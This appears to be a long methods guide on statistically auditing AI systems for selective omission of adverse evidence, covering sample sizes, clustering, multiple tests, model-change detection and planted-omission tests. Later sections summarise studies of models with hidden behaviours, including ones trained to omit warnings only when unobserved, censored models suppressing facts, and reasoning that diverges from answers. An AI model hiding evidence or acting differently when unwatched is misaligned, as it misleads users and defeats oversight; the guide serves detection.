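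## How many questions, repeats and sources an audit needs

An auditor should fix the sample size before collecting any answers, based on the smallest omission worth detecting. Suppose company A's assistant includes the adverse evidence in 40% of its answers about rivals but only 30% of its answers about company A. One reader in ten then misses a criticism that the assistant would have passed on about a rival, and most auditors would want to detect that. If the figure for company A is 35%, one reader in twenty misses it. Detecting this smaller gap takes a much larger audit, which might be justified if the subject is a drug's side effects but not if it is a phone's battery life.

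For two groups of *n* independent answers with inclusion rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual formula is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, counting gaps in either direction, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Separating 40% from 30% takes about 350 answers per group, and separating it from 35% takes about 1,470, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed. With only 100 answers per group, the auditor would detect the ten-point gap about a third of the time, so passing such an audit is weak evidence that a developer's AI does not withhold evidence.

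Asking matched questions about company A and a rival reduces the number of questions an audit needs. If only one of the two answers includes the adverse evidence in 30% of pairs, as in the earlier example, detecting a ten-point gap takes about 230 pairs. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends the same approach for comparing two models, because whatever makes a question hard tends to affect both, and much of that effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Adding company C's assistant as a control requires more questions. At the rates in the earlier example, detecting a ten-point excess takes about 560 questions per rate, before any reduction from matching.

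A comparison with an evidence pool needs fewer answers, because the auditor knows what share of the pool is adverse and only the citations vary by chance. With 20 documents per question, 8 of them adverse, and 5 citations per answer, about 47 independent questions are enough to detect a system that drops a fifth of the expected adverse citations. Detecting the loss of a tenth takes about 190. Fewer questions are needed when each answer cites more documents. Detecting the loss of a fifth takes about 140 questions with two citations per answer and about 16 with ten.

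### Related answers carry less information

Those figures assume that every observation is independent. Sources in the same answer usually aren't, because they come from one search and an answer that favors one side tends to cite several sources for it. Questions on the same topic also draw on the same studies and websites. If a search engine ranks the main critical study of a sweetener very low, the answers to ten questions about the sweetener may all miss it, but the auditor has found one omission rather than ten.

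The *design effect* measures how much this inflates the variance. For groups of *m* related observations it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two observations in the same group: 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree.

In the 20-document example, the auditor found 160 adverse citations over 100 questions instead of the expected 200, which gave a *z* of −4.1. Suppose the questions covered ten topics, with ten questions on each, and $\rho$ was 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the auditor divides *z* by the square root of 2.8 and gets about −2.5. With a $\rho$ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and *z* is about −1.75, which most auditors would not treat as a finding.

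Even the −2.5 overstates the evidence. Under the normal distribution, a result that extreme in either direction has a probability of 1.4%, but this assumes a well-measured variance, and the auditor has only ten topics from which to measure it. The *t* distribution allows for this and gives 3.6%. It still assumes that results for different topics follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, and ten topics are too few to check that. A cruder test avoids the assumption by counting the topics that show a shortfall. If shortfalls and surpluses were equally likely, at least nine of the ten topics would differ in the same direction 2.1% of the time, and at least eight would 11% of the time.

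Asking more questions on the same ten topics won't help much. With a $\rho$ of 0.2, any number of questions on ten topics provides no more information than 50 independent questions. Spreading the same 100 questions over 50 topics would lower the design effect to 1.2 and give a *z* of about −3.75.

Auditors can estimate $\rho$ in a pilot or calculate the variance directly from the results. Miller brought the direct method, *clustered standard errors*, to language-model evaluation from the social sciences. The auditor subtracts the overall average from the score on each of the *n* questions and adds up the differences within each group *c* to get a total, $D_c$. The standard error is then

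$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

If questions in the same group tend to score above or below the average together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which asks each of 250 maths problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, implying a design effect of about 3.5 and a $\rho$ of about 0.28. These correlations concern whether answers were correct, and choices of sources may be more or less correlated, but the results suggest that a $\rho$ of 0.2 is not an extreme assumption.

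Later work found that the correction fails in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true scores. Even with 100 independent questions, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Miller's clustered intervals were also too narrow for small samples of grouped questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison somewhat favoured that model because the simulated data came from it, but Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than ordinary ones in tests with mismatched assumptions. Clustered errors have still become a standard tool, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes them.

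The simplest approach for an omission audit is to reduce each topic to one number, such as the adverse citations found minus the number expected, and calculate the variance from the spread of those numbers. This accounts for both related sources and related questions. About 50 topics are enough to lower the *t* cutoff to 2.01, close to the normal distribution's 1.96.

### More questions or more repeats

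An auditor who can afford 1,000 answers could ask 1,000 questions once or 100 questions ten times. Two kinds of variation decide which is better. *Between-question variance* reflects differences in the average result from one question to another, and *within-question variance* reflects how much answers to the same question differ. With *n* questions asked *K* times each,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{nK}}.$$

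Suppose the auditor measures the share of adverse sources in each answer, with a between-question variance of 0.03 and a within-question variance of 0.09. A thousand questions asked once give a standard error of 0.011. A hundred questions asked ten times each give 0.020, about the same as 308 questions asked once. Repeats reduce only the error from within-question variance, so even unlimited repeats of 100 questions would leave a standard error of 0.017.

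Messing (2026) found the same pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. For the same budget, asking each question three times in the same words produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as asking new questions and, once those ran out, using new wordings.

The arithmetic changes when questions are expensive. An MMLU question comes with its answer, but an omission audit may need a new evidence pool for every question. If a question costs $c_q$ to prepare and each answer costs $c_a$ to collect and label, the best number of repeats is

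$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_q}{c_a} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}}.$$

If a pool takes three hours and an answer takes 15 minutes, the best *K* is 6. With 450 hours, the auditor could ask 138 questions once, for a standard error of 0.029, or 100 questions six times, for 0.021. Asking 120 questions three times would give 0.022, so most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats.

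Some tasks require repeats, such as running a permutation test on a single question or listing everything a system can supply. Repeats also help when the audit concerns only the questions asked, such as a fixed list of 100 questions about one recalled drug. The between-question term then drops out of the standard error, which is 0.0095 with ten repeats of each question.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the between-question term by $1 - M/N_0$ when the auditor samples *M* questions from a finite list of $N_0$. Asking half the questions on the list therefore halves that term.

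The number of repeats can vary by question. *Position* (2025), a proposal to ground AI evaluation in a theory of capability, suggests a short pilot on every question, followed by extra repeats in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's results. This makes sense for a fixed list, but a short pilot can mislead. If a system cites a critical study in 20% of its answers, there is a 52% chance that either all three answers in a pilot will cite it or none will. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the question gets no extra repeats.

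Better allocation between new tasks and repeats can greatly reduce the number of outputs needed. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided a budget of 1,100 outputs between the two on a coding benchmark. Their intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%. Uniform sampling would need about twice as many outputs to match that median reduction. Scoring code is inexpensive, though, so an omission audit would have to add the cost of its evidence pools before using the method.

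A programming interface lets an auditor lower the *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, to get the same answer every time. Miller advises against this because it changes what the audit measures. A system that cites a warning in 60% of ordinary answers might cite it in every answer at zero temperature, and the auditor would miss that 40% of ordinary answers leave it out.

### Many tests and early looks

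An audit of 50 topics with no selective omission, each tested at the 5% level, will produce 2.5 false flags on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 92%, so an auditor who reports only the worst topic will usually report a false flag.

*Holm's procedure* limits the chance of any false flag to 5%. The auditor sorts the 50 probabilities from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and flags every topic before the first probability that is too large. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It compares the *i*-th smallest probability with *i* × 0.05/50, finds the largest *i* that passes, and flags that topic and all those with smaller probabilities. On average, no more than 5% of the flags will be false if the tests are independent.

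Suppose the five smallest probabilities are 0.0004, 0.0009, 0.0021, 0.0035 and 0.0060, and the rest are above 0.05. Holm's procedure flags two topics and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. Holm is safer for a public accusation, while Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable for choosing topics to investigate further. Either way, the correction has to cover every test the auditor ran. *Evalci* applies it to all pairwise comparisons, including those a user might prefer to leave out of the write-up.

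Stricter significance thresholds require larger samples. Testing each of 50 topics at 0.1% instead of 5% raises the sample needed to detect a ten-point gap from about 350 to about 770 answers per group and topic. Few auditors can collect that many, so it is usually better to run one main test across all topics and treat results for single topics as leads.

Checking the results while answers are still arriving has a similar effect. If the auditor tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the sample and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate is about 14%. One remedy, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming devised for medical trials in 1979, requires much stronger evidence at early checks. With five checks, the overall rate stays at 5% if *z* must exceed 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 in turn. The auditor can still stop early if the omission is blatant, and loses very little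 power if the audit runs to the full sample.

Continuous monitoring has no planned final check, so it needs a different rule. To test whether one-sided answers favour one direction, the auditor can start a score at 1, multiply it by 1.4 whenever an answer omits the adverse side and by 0.6 whenever one omits the favourable side, and flag the system if the score ever reaches 20. The multipliers compare a system that omits the adverse side in 70% of its one-sided answers with one that does so in half of them. If the system has no preference and the evidence is balanced, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor checks. If the true rate is 70%, the score takes about 40 one-sided answers on average to reach 20. The rule assumes that answers are independent, so a burst of questions about one news story could still cause a false alarm.

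### When the auditor finds none

A count of zero can look more conclusive than it is. Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, used Claude to screen about 3,000 records for a literature review. They then checked some of the rejected papers, including 90 that Claude had rejected with high confidence, and found none of those 90 relevant.

The true share of relevant papers could still have been above zero. If it were 3.3%, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in 90 independent draws. In general, finding none in *n* draws gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, known as the *rule of three*. Li and colleagues report a limit of about 4% because they used a different formula, the Wilson interval.

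The team's other sample shows why the limit matters. They checked 60 papers that the model had rejected with medium confidence and again confirmed none as relevant. But nine had looked promising enough to need a closer reading, so the team reviewed the rest of the medium-confidence group and found 12 relevant papers.

Suppose none of 90 answers cites a regulator's report. The system could still cite it in up to 3.3% of answers, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 answers, all without the citation. If the 90 answers come from related questions with a design effect of 2.8, they are equivalent to about 32 independent answers, and the limit rises to about 9%. The auditor has to estimate $\rho$, the correlation between related answers, from other data because these answers don't vary.

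Bowyer and colleagues point out that the ordinary formula for a confidence interval fails when every result is the same, because the interval's width shrinks to zero, which implies certainty. The formula is also unreliable with small counts. If 2 of 20 answers include the adverse evidence, the ordinary 95% interval runs from −3% to 23%. The Wilson interval runs from 3% to 30%, and standard software calculates it just as easily.

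### If the model changes during the audit

A large audit can take weeks, during which the company may replace or retrain the model. Asking the questions in random order spreads the effect of the change over both groups, but the result then combines answers from two systems.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect such changes from outside. The auditor sends the same prompts at two different times and calculates

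$$\text{distance} = \overline{k}_{\text{earlier}} + \overline{k}_{\text{later}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{between}},$$

where each $\overline{k}$ is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, both from the earlier sample, both from the later one, or one from each. Their measure of similarity counts the positions at which two texts have the same word fragment or character. To find out how large a distance chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle the dates on the answers, as with the wording labels in a permutation test.

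With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of five open models with a median power of 77.4%. It detected a milder form of compression much less often. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using Meta's published models as the reference, and found that 11 served something different. Each check cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed.

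Those models are now old, but the method still suits a closed system because it needs only the system's answers. A later test, which *DiFR* (2025) attributes to Zhu and colleagues, compares each output with about 100 outputs from a copy of the model that the auditor runs, but an auditor of a closed commercial system has no such copy.

A system that searches the web can change its answers because the news changed, so the auditor should run the test on prompts that need no search, such as continuing a paragraph from an encyclopedia. These prompts can reveal a change to the model even though they differ from the audited questions. Gao and colleagues found that training a model further on computer code visibly changed how it continued Wikipedia articles. The test could still miss a change to the search component, so it is useful to add a fixed set of search questions.

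Daily checks for a month at the 5% level would cause 1.5 false alarms on average, so they need the same correction as any other set of tests. If a check finds a change, the auditor can analyse the answers from before and after the change separately. Each part then has a smaller sample, which is a good reason to collect answers quickly.

### Beyond the chosen questions and judges

A result may be precise for the questions and labellers in the audit but fail to hold for others. *New Report*, which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2026, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. NIST tested 22 AI models and recommends considering statistical mixed models, which estimate variation between questions and within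 each question together. Mixed models often gave narrower intervals for the wider population than simple averages did, but they require more assumptions.

An interval applies only to the set of questions the auditor could have drawn. If all the questions come from a website about US political controversies, the auditor learns little about how the system handles medical evidence or Brazilian politics, even with a thousand questions.

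The choice of judge model can matter more than the number of questions. Messing had three judge models rate 141 responses to safety prompts and estimated how much each part of the process contributed to the variance of the average score. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreements between judges about particular responses for 16.7%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. In this application and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that included these sources of variance.

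Asking more questions can't reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge. Suppose the average adverse share varies across equally plausible judges with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. For the audit of 1,000 questions, the standard error is then about 0.041 with one judge, instead of 0.011, and about 0.023 with four. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore this variation, contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew, because they narrowed around one judge's estimate.

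Using the same judge for both groups doesn't necessarily solve this, because its errors can differ between the groups. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, had three small models judge chatbot answers to questions about mental health. On one set of answers, with one judge, the chatbot appeared to recommend seeing a doctor more often when patients wrote without much detail. With another judge, it appeared to do so less often. Both differences were statistically significant. The judges' average agreement on the chatbot's recommendations was only 0.118 by Cohen's kappa. Larger judges would probably agree more, but a large sample didn't prevent this contradiction. The auditor should therefore run the main test with each judge separately before combining them.

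A few judges are usually enough. In Messing's safety example, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with eight repeats and five wordings cost 120 times as much as the one with a single judge and wording, and reduced the error by only another 5%. Wording contributed little here because Messing's variants kept the meaning constant, but contested terms would probably matter more.

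### Sample sizes for the three comparisons

To plan a comparison of wordings, the auditor can use Miller's formula for paired differences:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\omega^2 + 2\sigma^2_{\text{within}}/K)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the average change in adverse share the auditor wants to detect, $\omega^2$ is the variance of that change across questions, and *K* is the number of repeats per wording. With a within-question variance of 0.09, an $\omega^2$ of 0.02 and a $\delta$ of ten percentage points, the auditor needs about 157 questions asked once in each wording, or 44 asked five times in each. The second plan takes 440 answers instead of 314, but it needs far fewer questions and provides enough repeats to test a single question.

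The sample sizes in the table give 80% power at a two-sided 5% level, assuming one question per topic and perfect labels. If there are several questions per topic, the auditor should multiply the sample size by the design effect. Labelling errors also increase the required sample size, by a factor of about 1.8 for a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.90.

| Comparison | Unit | Reference distribution | Sample size |
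|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled answers: which side is missing | One answer per question | An even split of one-sided answers, or the split that the evidence pool implies | About 50 one-sided answers to detect a 70–30 split, or 170 questions if 30% of answers are one-sided |
| Pooled answers: with and without a stake | Matched pair of questions | Equal numbers of pairs favouring each company | About 230 pairs to detect a 10-point gap, if the two answers differ in 30% of pairs |
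| Cited sources against an independent search | Adverse shortfall per question | Random draws from each question's pool (hypergeometric) | About 50 questions to detect the loss of a fifth of adverse citations, or 190 for a tenth, with 5 citations from 20 documents |
| The same question in different words | Difference between wordings for each question, averaged over repeats | Wording labels shuffled within each question | About 45 questions, asked five times in each of two wordings, to detect a 10-point change in adverse share |

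## Testing the audit with planted omissions and acting on a flag

The sample sizes in the table assume unrelated topics, perfect labels and a fair evidence pool. Real audits fall short on all three, so their false alarm rate and power can differ from the calculated ones. Before trusting a result, the auditor should run the whole procedure on systems whose behaviour is known.

### Two copies of the same system

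The easiest test is to compare a system with itself. The auditor collects two batches of answers from one system, calls one "audited" and the other "reference", and labels and analyses both as in the real audit. The batches differ only by chance, so every flag is a false alarm. A test at the 5% level should flag about five of 100 such comparisons. The probability of 12 or more flags by chance is only 0.4%, so if the test flags 12, the auditor should check whether the analysis treats related answers as independent. With a design effect of 2.8, that mistake would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 24%.

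The two batches have to differ in the same ways as the groups in the real audit. If the audit will compare answers about company A with answers about other companies, the batches need to cover different topics. When both batches contain answers to the same questions, the peculiarities of each topic cancel out, and the false alarm rate looks lower than it will be in practice.

Few auditors can run 100 fresh comparisons, but they can often reuse recorded results. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) looked for the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. The researchers kept the recorded results of each audit, shuffled which answers counted as errors, and repeated the analysis 50,000 times without calling the model again. Any pattern found after shuffling is false. In an audit of 115 questions with 41 candidate patterns, the researchers' own method reported at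 least one false pattern in 23.0% of the shuffles, compared with 4.6% for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. When they also required each pattern to reappear in questions they had set aside, the figures fell to 8.5% and 1.4%.

Comparing copies cannot reveal a fault that affects both equally. To test for such a fault in the labelling, an auditor using an evidence pool can write a short program that picks five documents at random from each question's pool, then show these to the labellers in the same form as real citations. If the labellers find a smaller adverse share among the random picks than in the pool, the difference comes from the labelling. This test cannot detect a biased pool, because the random picks will still match it, so the auditor has to check the pool separately.

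### Removing adverse documents on purpose

To measure the audit's power, the auditor needs a system that omits adverse evidence at a known rate. An outsider can't alter a commercial product, but can build a stand-in by connecting a search step they control to a model that accepts documents through an API. A filter between the two deletes each adverse document with a fixed probability. The auditor collects answers at several deletion rates, mixes them so that labellers can't tell which rate produced which answer, and plots the share of audits that raise a flag at each rate.

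The table gives the expected curve for the invented example with 20 documents per question, 8 of them adverse, and 5 citations per answer. The values hold if the system chooses at random from the documents the filter leaves and the audit flags any shortfall of more than 1.96 standard deviations.

| Adverse documents removed | Adverse citations per answer | Audits that flag, 20 questions | Audits that flag, 50 questions |
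|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 1.65 | 36% | 72% |
| 50% | 1.22 | 96% | Over 99% |
| 100% | 0 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Deleting a quarter of the adverse documents removes only about 17% of the adverse citations, because the remaining adverse documents have less competition for citations. The auditor should report the drop in adverse citations as well as the share of documents deleted. If the measured curve is lower than the calculated one, the most likely causes are labelling errors and related questions.

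To estimate each point on the curve, the auditor can collect a few hundred labelled answers at that rate and have a computer draw many 50-question audits from them. This avoids repeating the whole audit hundreds of times per point.

Deleting documents also leaves the model with less to read, which could change its answers regardless of which side the deleted documents support. A useful control is a second filter that deletes the same number of documents without regard to side. The audit should flag this filter no more often than it flags an unfiltered system.

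The auditor should also check that each deletion worked. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the passages that supported the right answer, to see whether systems would decline to answer. On one set of questions, a system declined to answer 91.3%, gave unsupported wrong answers to 5.0%, and still answered 3.8% correctly. The model may have learned these correct answers in training. An auditor can find such cases by asking the same question without any documents, and by searching the remaining documents for the deleted finding.

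Intact answers are just as necessary when a language model looks for the omissions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers used for marking. Model reviewers detected wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. In one comparison, they detected additions at a rate 30 percentage points above their false alarm rate on intact keys. For omissions the margin was 9 points, with an interval from −1 to 20, so the reviewers may have had no ability to find them.

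When an audit finds nothing, a detection curve also shows how large an effect it could have missed. Repantis and colleagues found no confirmed error patterns in two public benchmarks, then planted a single pattern in simulated data to test whether their method could have found one. With settings that matched their 160-question audit, the method confirmed a 10-point difference in error rates only 3.3% of the time. It reached 80% power only for differences of about 36 or 37 points. They concluded that their benchmark audits could not rule out moderate differences.

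A low count of omissions can also mean that the labellers rejected real ones. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial systems that write medical notes, includes a check for this. The researchers had a model re-examine 40 possible omissions that a panel of models had rejected, and it judged three (7.5%) to be real. That model had also voted on the panel, so it was partly reviewing its own decisions. A person who had not seen the original verdicts would make a better reviewer.

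### Whether planted omissions resemble real ones

A filter that deletes whole documents imitates selective omission only crudely. A model given an adverse study can cite it for a harmless point, or mention the result in half a sentence, and such partial omissions are harder to find. In the test on medical notes, Fox and colleagues compared each altered note with its complete version. Their best general-purpose judge scored the altered note lower in 69% of pairs when every trace of the fact was gone, but in only 53% when the note still stated the fact somewhere else. An auditor who plants only complete omissions will probably overestimate the audit's power. Planting some partial omissions too would be better, for instance by deleting only the results section of an adverse study.

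The plausibility of the planted errors also matters. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a test of Gemini 3.0 Pro on documents with three planted errors each. The model was least likely to detect the most plausible errors, and it reported errors that did not exist. Its performance collapsed when it had to check many documents at once, but in that test it also had to fetch each one from the web, so the number of documents may not be the cause. The study ran each condition only once, but it would still be unwise to test an automated auditor only with obvious omissions.

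Instead of filtering documents, an auditor can train a model to misbehave, but the result still depends on the training method. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation. Some models learned the behaviour from documents that described it and others from conversations that demonstrated it. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With the best tool, one of the guesses was right in more than 80% of runs on the document-trained models. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared after stronger training against confessing. Both groups had the same behaviours, so testing the investigator only on the document-trained models would have greatly overstated its ability.

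In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to omit warnings about clear dangers, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review the response. A control model always gave the warnings. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the omissions, sampling 100 responses from each model each time, and could not tell the models apart. They then briefly trained both models on examples of omitted warnings, changing only 5% of the parameters, and the model with the hidden behaviour learned to omit warnings faster.

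That method requires permission to train the model, which outside auditors rarely have, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. Their result is discouraging for the comparisons an outsider can make. If a system withholds evidence only in conditions that the auditor's questions never create, the audit will miss it, even if it caught every omission planted with a filter. The audit should at least reproduce the conditions of ordinary use.

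### When researchers could see the suppressed material

In a few studies, researchers could see the information in a model's context, or the reasoning it wrote, before it gave a one-sided answer. These cases are closer to natural omission than omissions created by a filter.

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave small models a question and two documents with incompatible answers, such as 1996 and 1989 for the release of the first Pokémon game, and told them to point out any conflict. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters did so in 529 of 1,500 responses (35.3%). In 336 of these (22.4% of the total), it left the question open, and in the rest it favoured one document. Another 707 responses gave one document's answer without mentioning the conflict. The remaining 264 were cut off or too weak to classify, so the number that left out the conflict could be somewhat higher. Under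 a different prompt that did not ask it to report conflicts, the model acknowledged the conflict in only 10.9% of responses.

The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the model that indicated which document it was using. Given one answer based on each document, the pattern correctly showed which was which 99.4% of the time. It followed the chosen document even when the researchers swapped the order of the two. Strengthening the pattern in one direction raised the share of answers based on the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and the opposite change lowered it to 32.2%, so the pattern influences the choice.

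This readout is of limited use to an auditor because it was clearest around the words of the answer, when anyone with both documents can already see which one the model followed. It was much weaker before the response began. Whether the model told the user about the conflict appeared to depend on a separate pattern, which the researchers could only partly control. Among 109 responses that had ignored the conflict despite the instruction, their strongest intervention made 46 acknowledge it.

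The experiment shows that a model can read two sides and report one without mentioning the other, even when told not to. It doesn't show selective omission, because Assefa and Cho didn't test whether the model preferred documents that favoured a particular party. They did the full analysis on only one model, which is much smaller than the 280-billion-parameter GopherCite, and used short factual conflicts instead of bodies of evidence. A language model assigned the labels, which were noisy when it was unclear whether an answer mentioned a conflict or ignored it. Larger models may disclose conflicts more often.

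A different approach is to compare a model's written reasoning with its final answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had censored and asked DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, to comment on each. Twelve topics produced an error or a blank response. In 72 others, about 11%, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. None of the 20 comparison topics, which had nothing to do with Chinese politics, produced either result.

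The comparison group has only twenty topics. If such topics also lost all their keywords 11% of the time, there would still be a 9.5% chance that none of the twenty did. The share of keywords that each answer kept is better evidence, and it was significantly lower for the sensitive topics. This measure can still err in both directions, because an answer can discuss a subject in other words, or repeat the keywords while leaving out every criticism.

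Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated its output as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency" and "objective" often appeared only in this expected answer. Some of these differences may come from the two models' writing styles, because V3 differs from R1 in more than suppression. Generating R1's answer a second time would have shown how many words change by chance.

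The reasoning text may be unreliable. Assefa and Cho cite earlier research in which models' explanations misrepresented how they had reached their answers. Material can also be missing from both the reasoning and the answer. On historical topics, Qiu and colleagues found that R1's answers closely matched what they expected from its reasoning, although about a quarter of those topics triggered censorship. They suggest that the model may have strayed from the question in both its reasoning and its answers. A gap between reasoning and answer is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a system that shows no gap may still be withholding evidence.

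Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used censored models to test methods for making models honest. They argue that artificially implanted concealment may be easier to detect than the natural kind. They wrote 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and compiled more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might include. They used a judge model to record whether an answer mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact. Across ten answers per question, one small Qwen model supplied 26% of the facts. After the researchers trained it on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it supplied 73%, so many of the missing facts must already have been stored in the model.

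These two versions of one model would make a good test for an audit, which should find more missing facts in the original than in the retrained version. The researchers chose questions that the models often answered falsely, so 26% is not a typical rate for political questions. Also, many of the failures were refusals or false statements, which are easier to notice than missing evidence.

### What a flag is worth

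Even a well-tested audit can raise mostly false flags if selective omission is rare. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 topics, and the system selectively omits evidence on 5% of them. On average, an audit with 80% power flags 40 of the 50 affected topics, and with a 5% false alarm rate it also flags 47.5 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 87.5 flags, or about 46%, are correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of topics affected and $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate,

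$$P(\text{affected} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\text{power} \times \pi}{\text{power} \times \pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

If 20% of topics are affected, 80% of the flags are correct, but this falls to about 14% if only 1% of topics are affected. Nobody knows the true share of affected topics in advance, so the auditor should give the percentage of correct flags for a range of plausible values.

Testing the flagged topics again with new questions makes a flag much more reliable. Of the 87.5 flagged topics, the second test would flag about 32 of the affected ones and 2.4 of the others, so 93% of the topics flagged twice would be affected. The 93% figure assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If the auditor's pool for a topic lacks half of the favourable studies, the second test will repeat the first test's false alarm.

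### Innocent explanations

A shortfall can be real even if the system doesn't respond to a page's conclusions. The auditor can check a prediction from each of these explanations.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Paywalls | Compare only pages that anyone can read | The shortfall disappears |
| Length limits | Ask for much longer answers | Both sides gain evidence, and the adverse share stays close to the pool's |
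| Index gaps | Ask for the missing page by its exact title, and for favourable pages from the same website | The system can't find either |
| Recency | Compare adverse and favourable items from the same year | The system cites both equally often |
| Poor study quality | Grade each study's methods with its results hidden, then compare studies of the same grade | The system cites both sides equally often within each grade |
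| Caution about injected text | Present favourable claims in the same suspicious format | The system leaves them out too |

Brevity is a weaker defence of an omission than it appears, because shortening an answer should remove evidence from both sides equally. If the adverse evidence appears only when the user asks for a longer answer, the system is putting that evidence last, and most users will never see it.

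The Claude Opus 4.5 snapshot may have ignored invented news about Anthropic because it was cautious about injected text. Such caution is a plausible explanation for leaving pages out when they look unreliable or contain instructions, but not when the missing page is an ordinary journal article.

If poor quality explains the whole shortfall, the AI did not selectively omit evidence. Paywalls, index gaps and a preference for recent pages make an omission less serious but don't rule it out.

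### Following up a flag

The auditor should start with the follow-up that takes the least work and stop if it doesn't confirm the flag. Asking new questions about the flagged topic takes the least work because the labelling rules and most of the evidence pool already exist. Before collecting the answers, the auditor writes down which side's evidence is expected to be missing and how large the shortfall must be to count. Repantis and colleagues required a difference of at least ten percentage points in the same direction as the original flag. For a serious accusation, it is worth having someone else build a new evidence pool.

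If the pattern recurs, the auditor asks the system for the missing evidence, and should also ask for matching favourable items that it left out. If the system can describe eight of the ten missing studies in each group, it had access to both kinds. If it can describe only two of the adverse studies, its search probably misses the adverse evidence.

The next step is to ask the question again with one document's conclusion reversed. The auditor supplies the documents through a programming interface so that nothing else changes. *RAG-Stress* (2026) uses this kind of edit to test how far models rely on the passages they receive. It pairs each passage with an edited twin that differs only in the statement containing the answer, and it keeps the other documents in the same order. For an audit, the twins would be two versions of a study, one finding harm and the other finding none. This is a stronger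 test than CiteChoice's swap of page positions because it changes only the document's conclusion, which is what the accusation concerns.

Suppose the auditor does this for 100 studies. The system cites both versions of 24 studies, neither version of 44, only the favourable version of 23 and only the adverse version of 9. If the conclusion made no difference, the favourable version would be the one cited in at least 23 of the 32 studies with only one version cited 1.0% of the time, by the sign test. The two versions have the same methods, length, date and position, so none of these can explain the difference.

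The edits have to be plausible to the model. If a model has learned that a drug is safe, it may discount a study that reports harm. Zahraei and colleagues found that models summarised documents less faithfully when the content conflicted with what the models had learned. Using little-known or invented subjects reduces this problem. The replay tests only how the model uses the documents it receives, so it would not detect a biased search.

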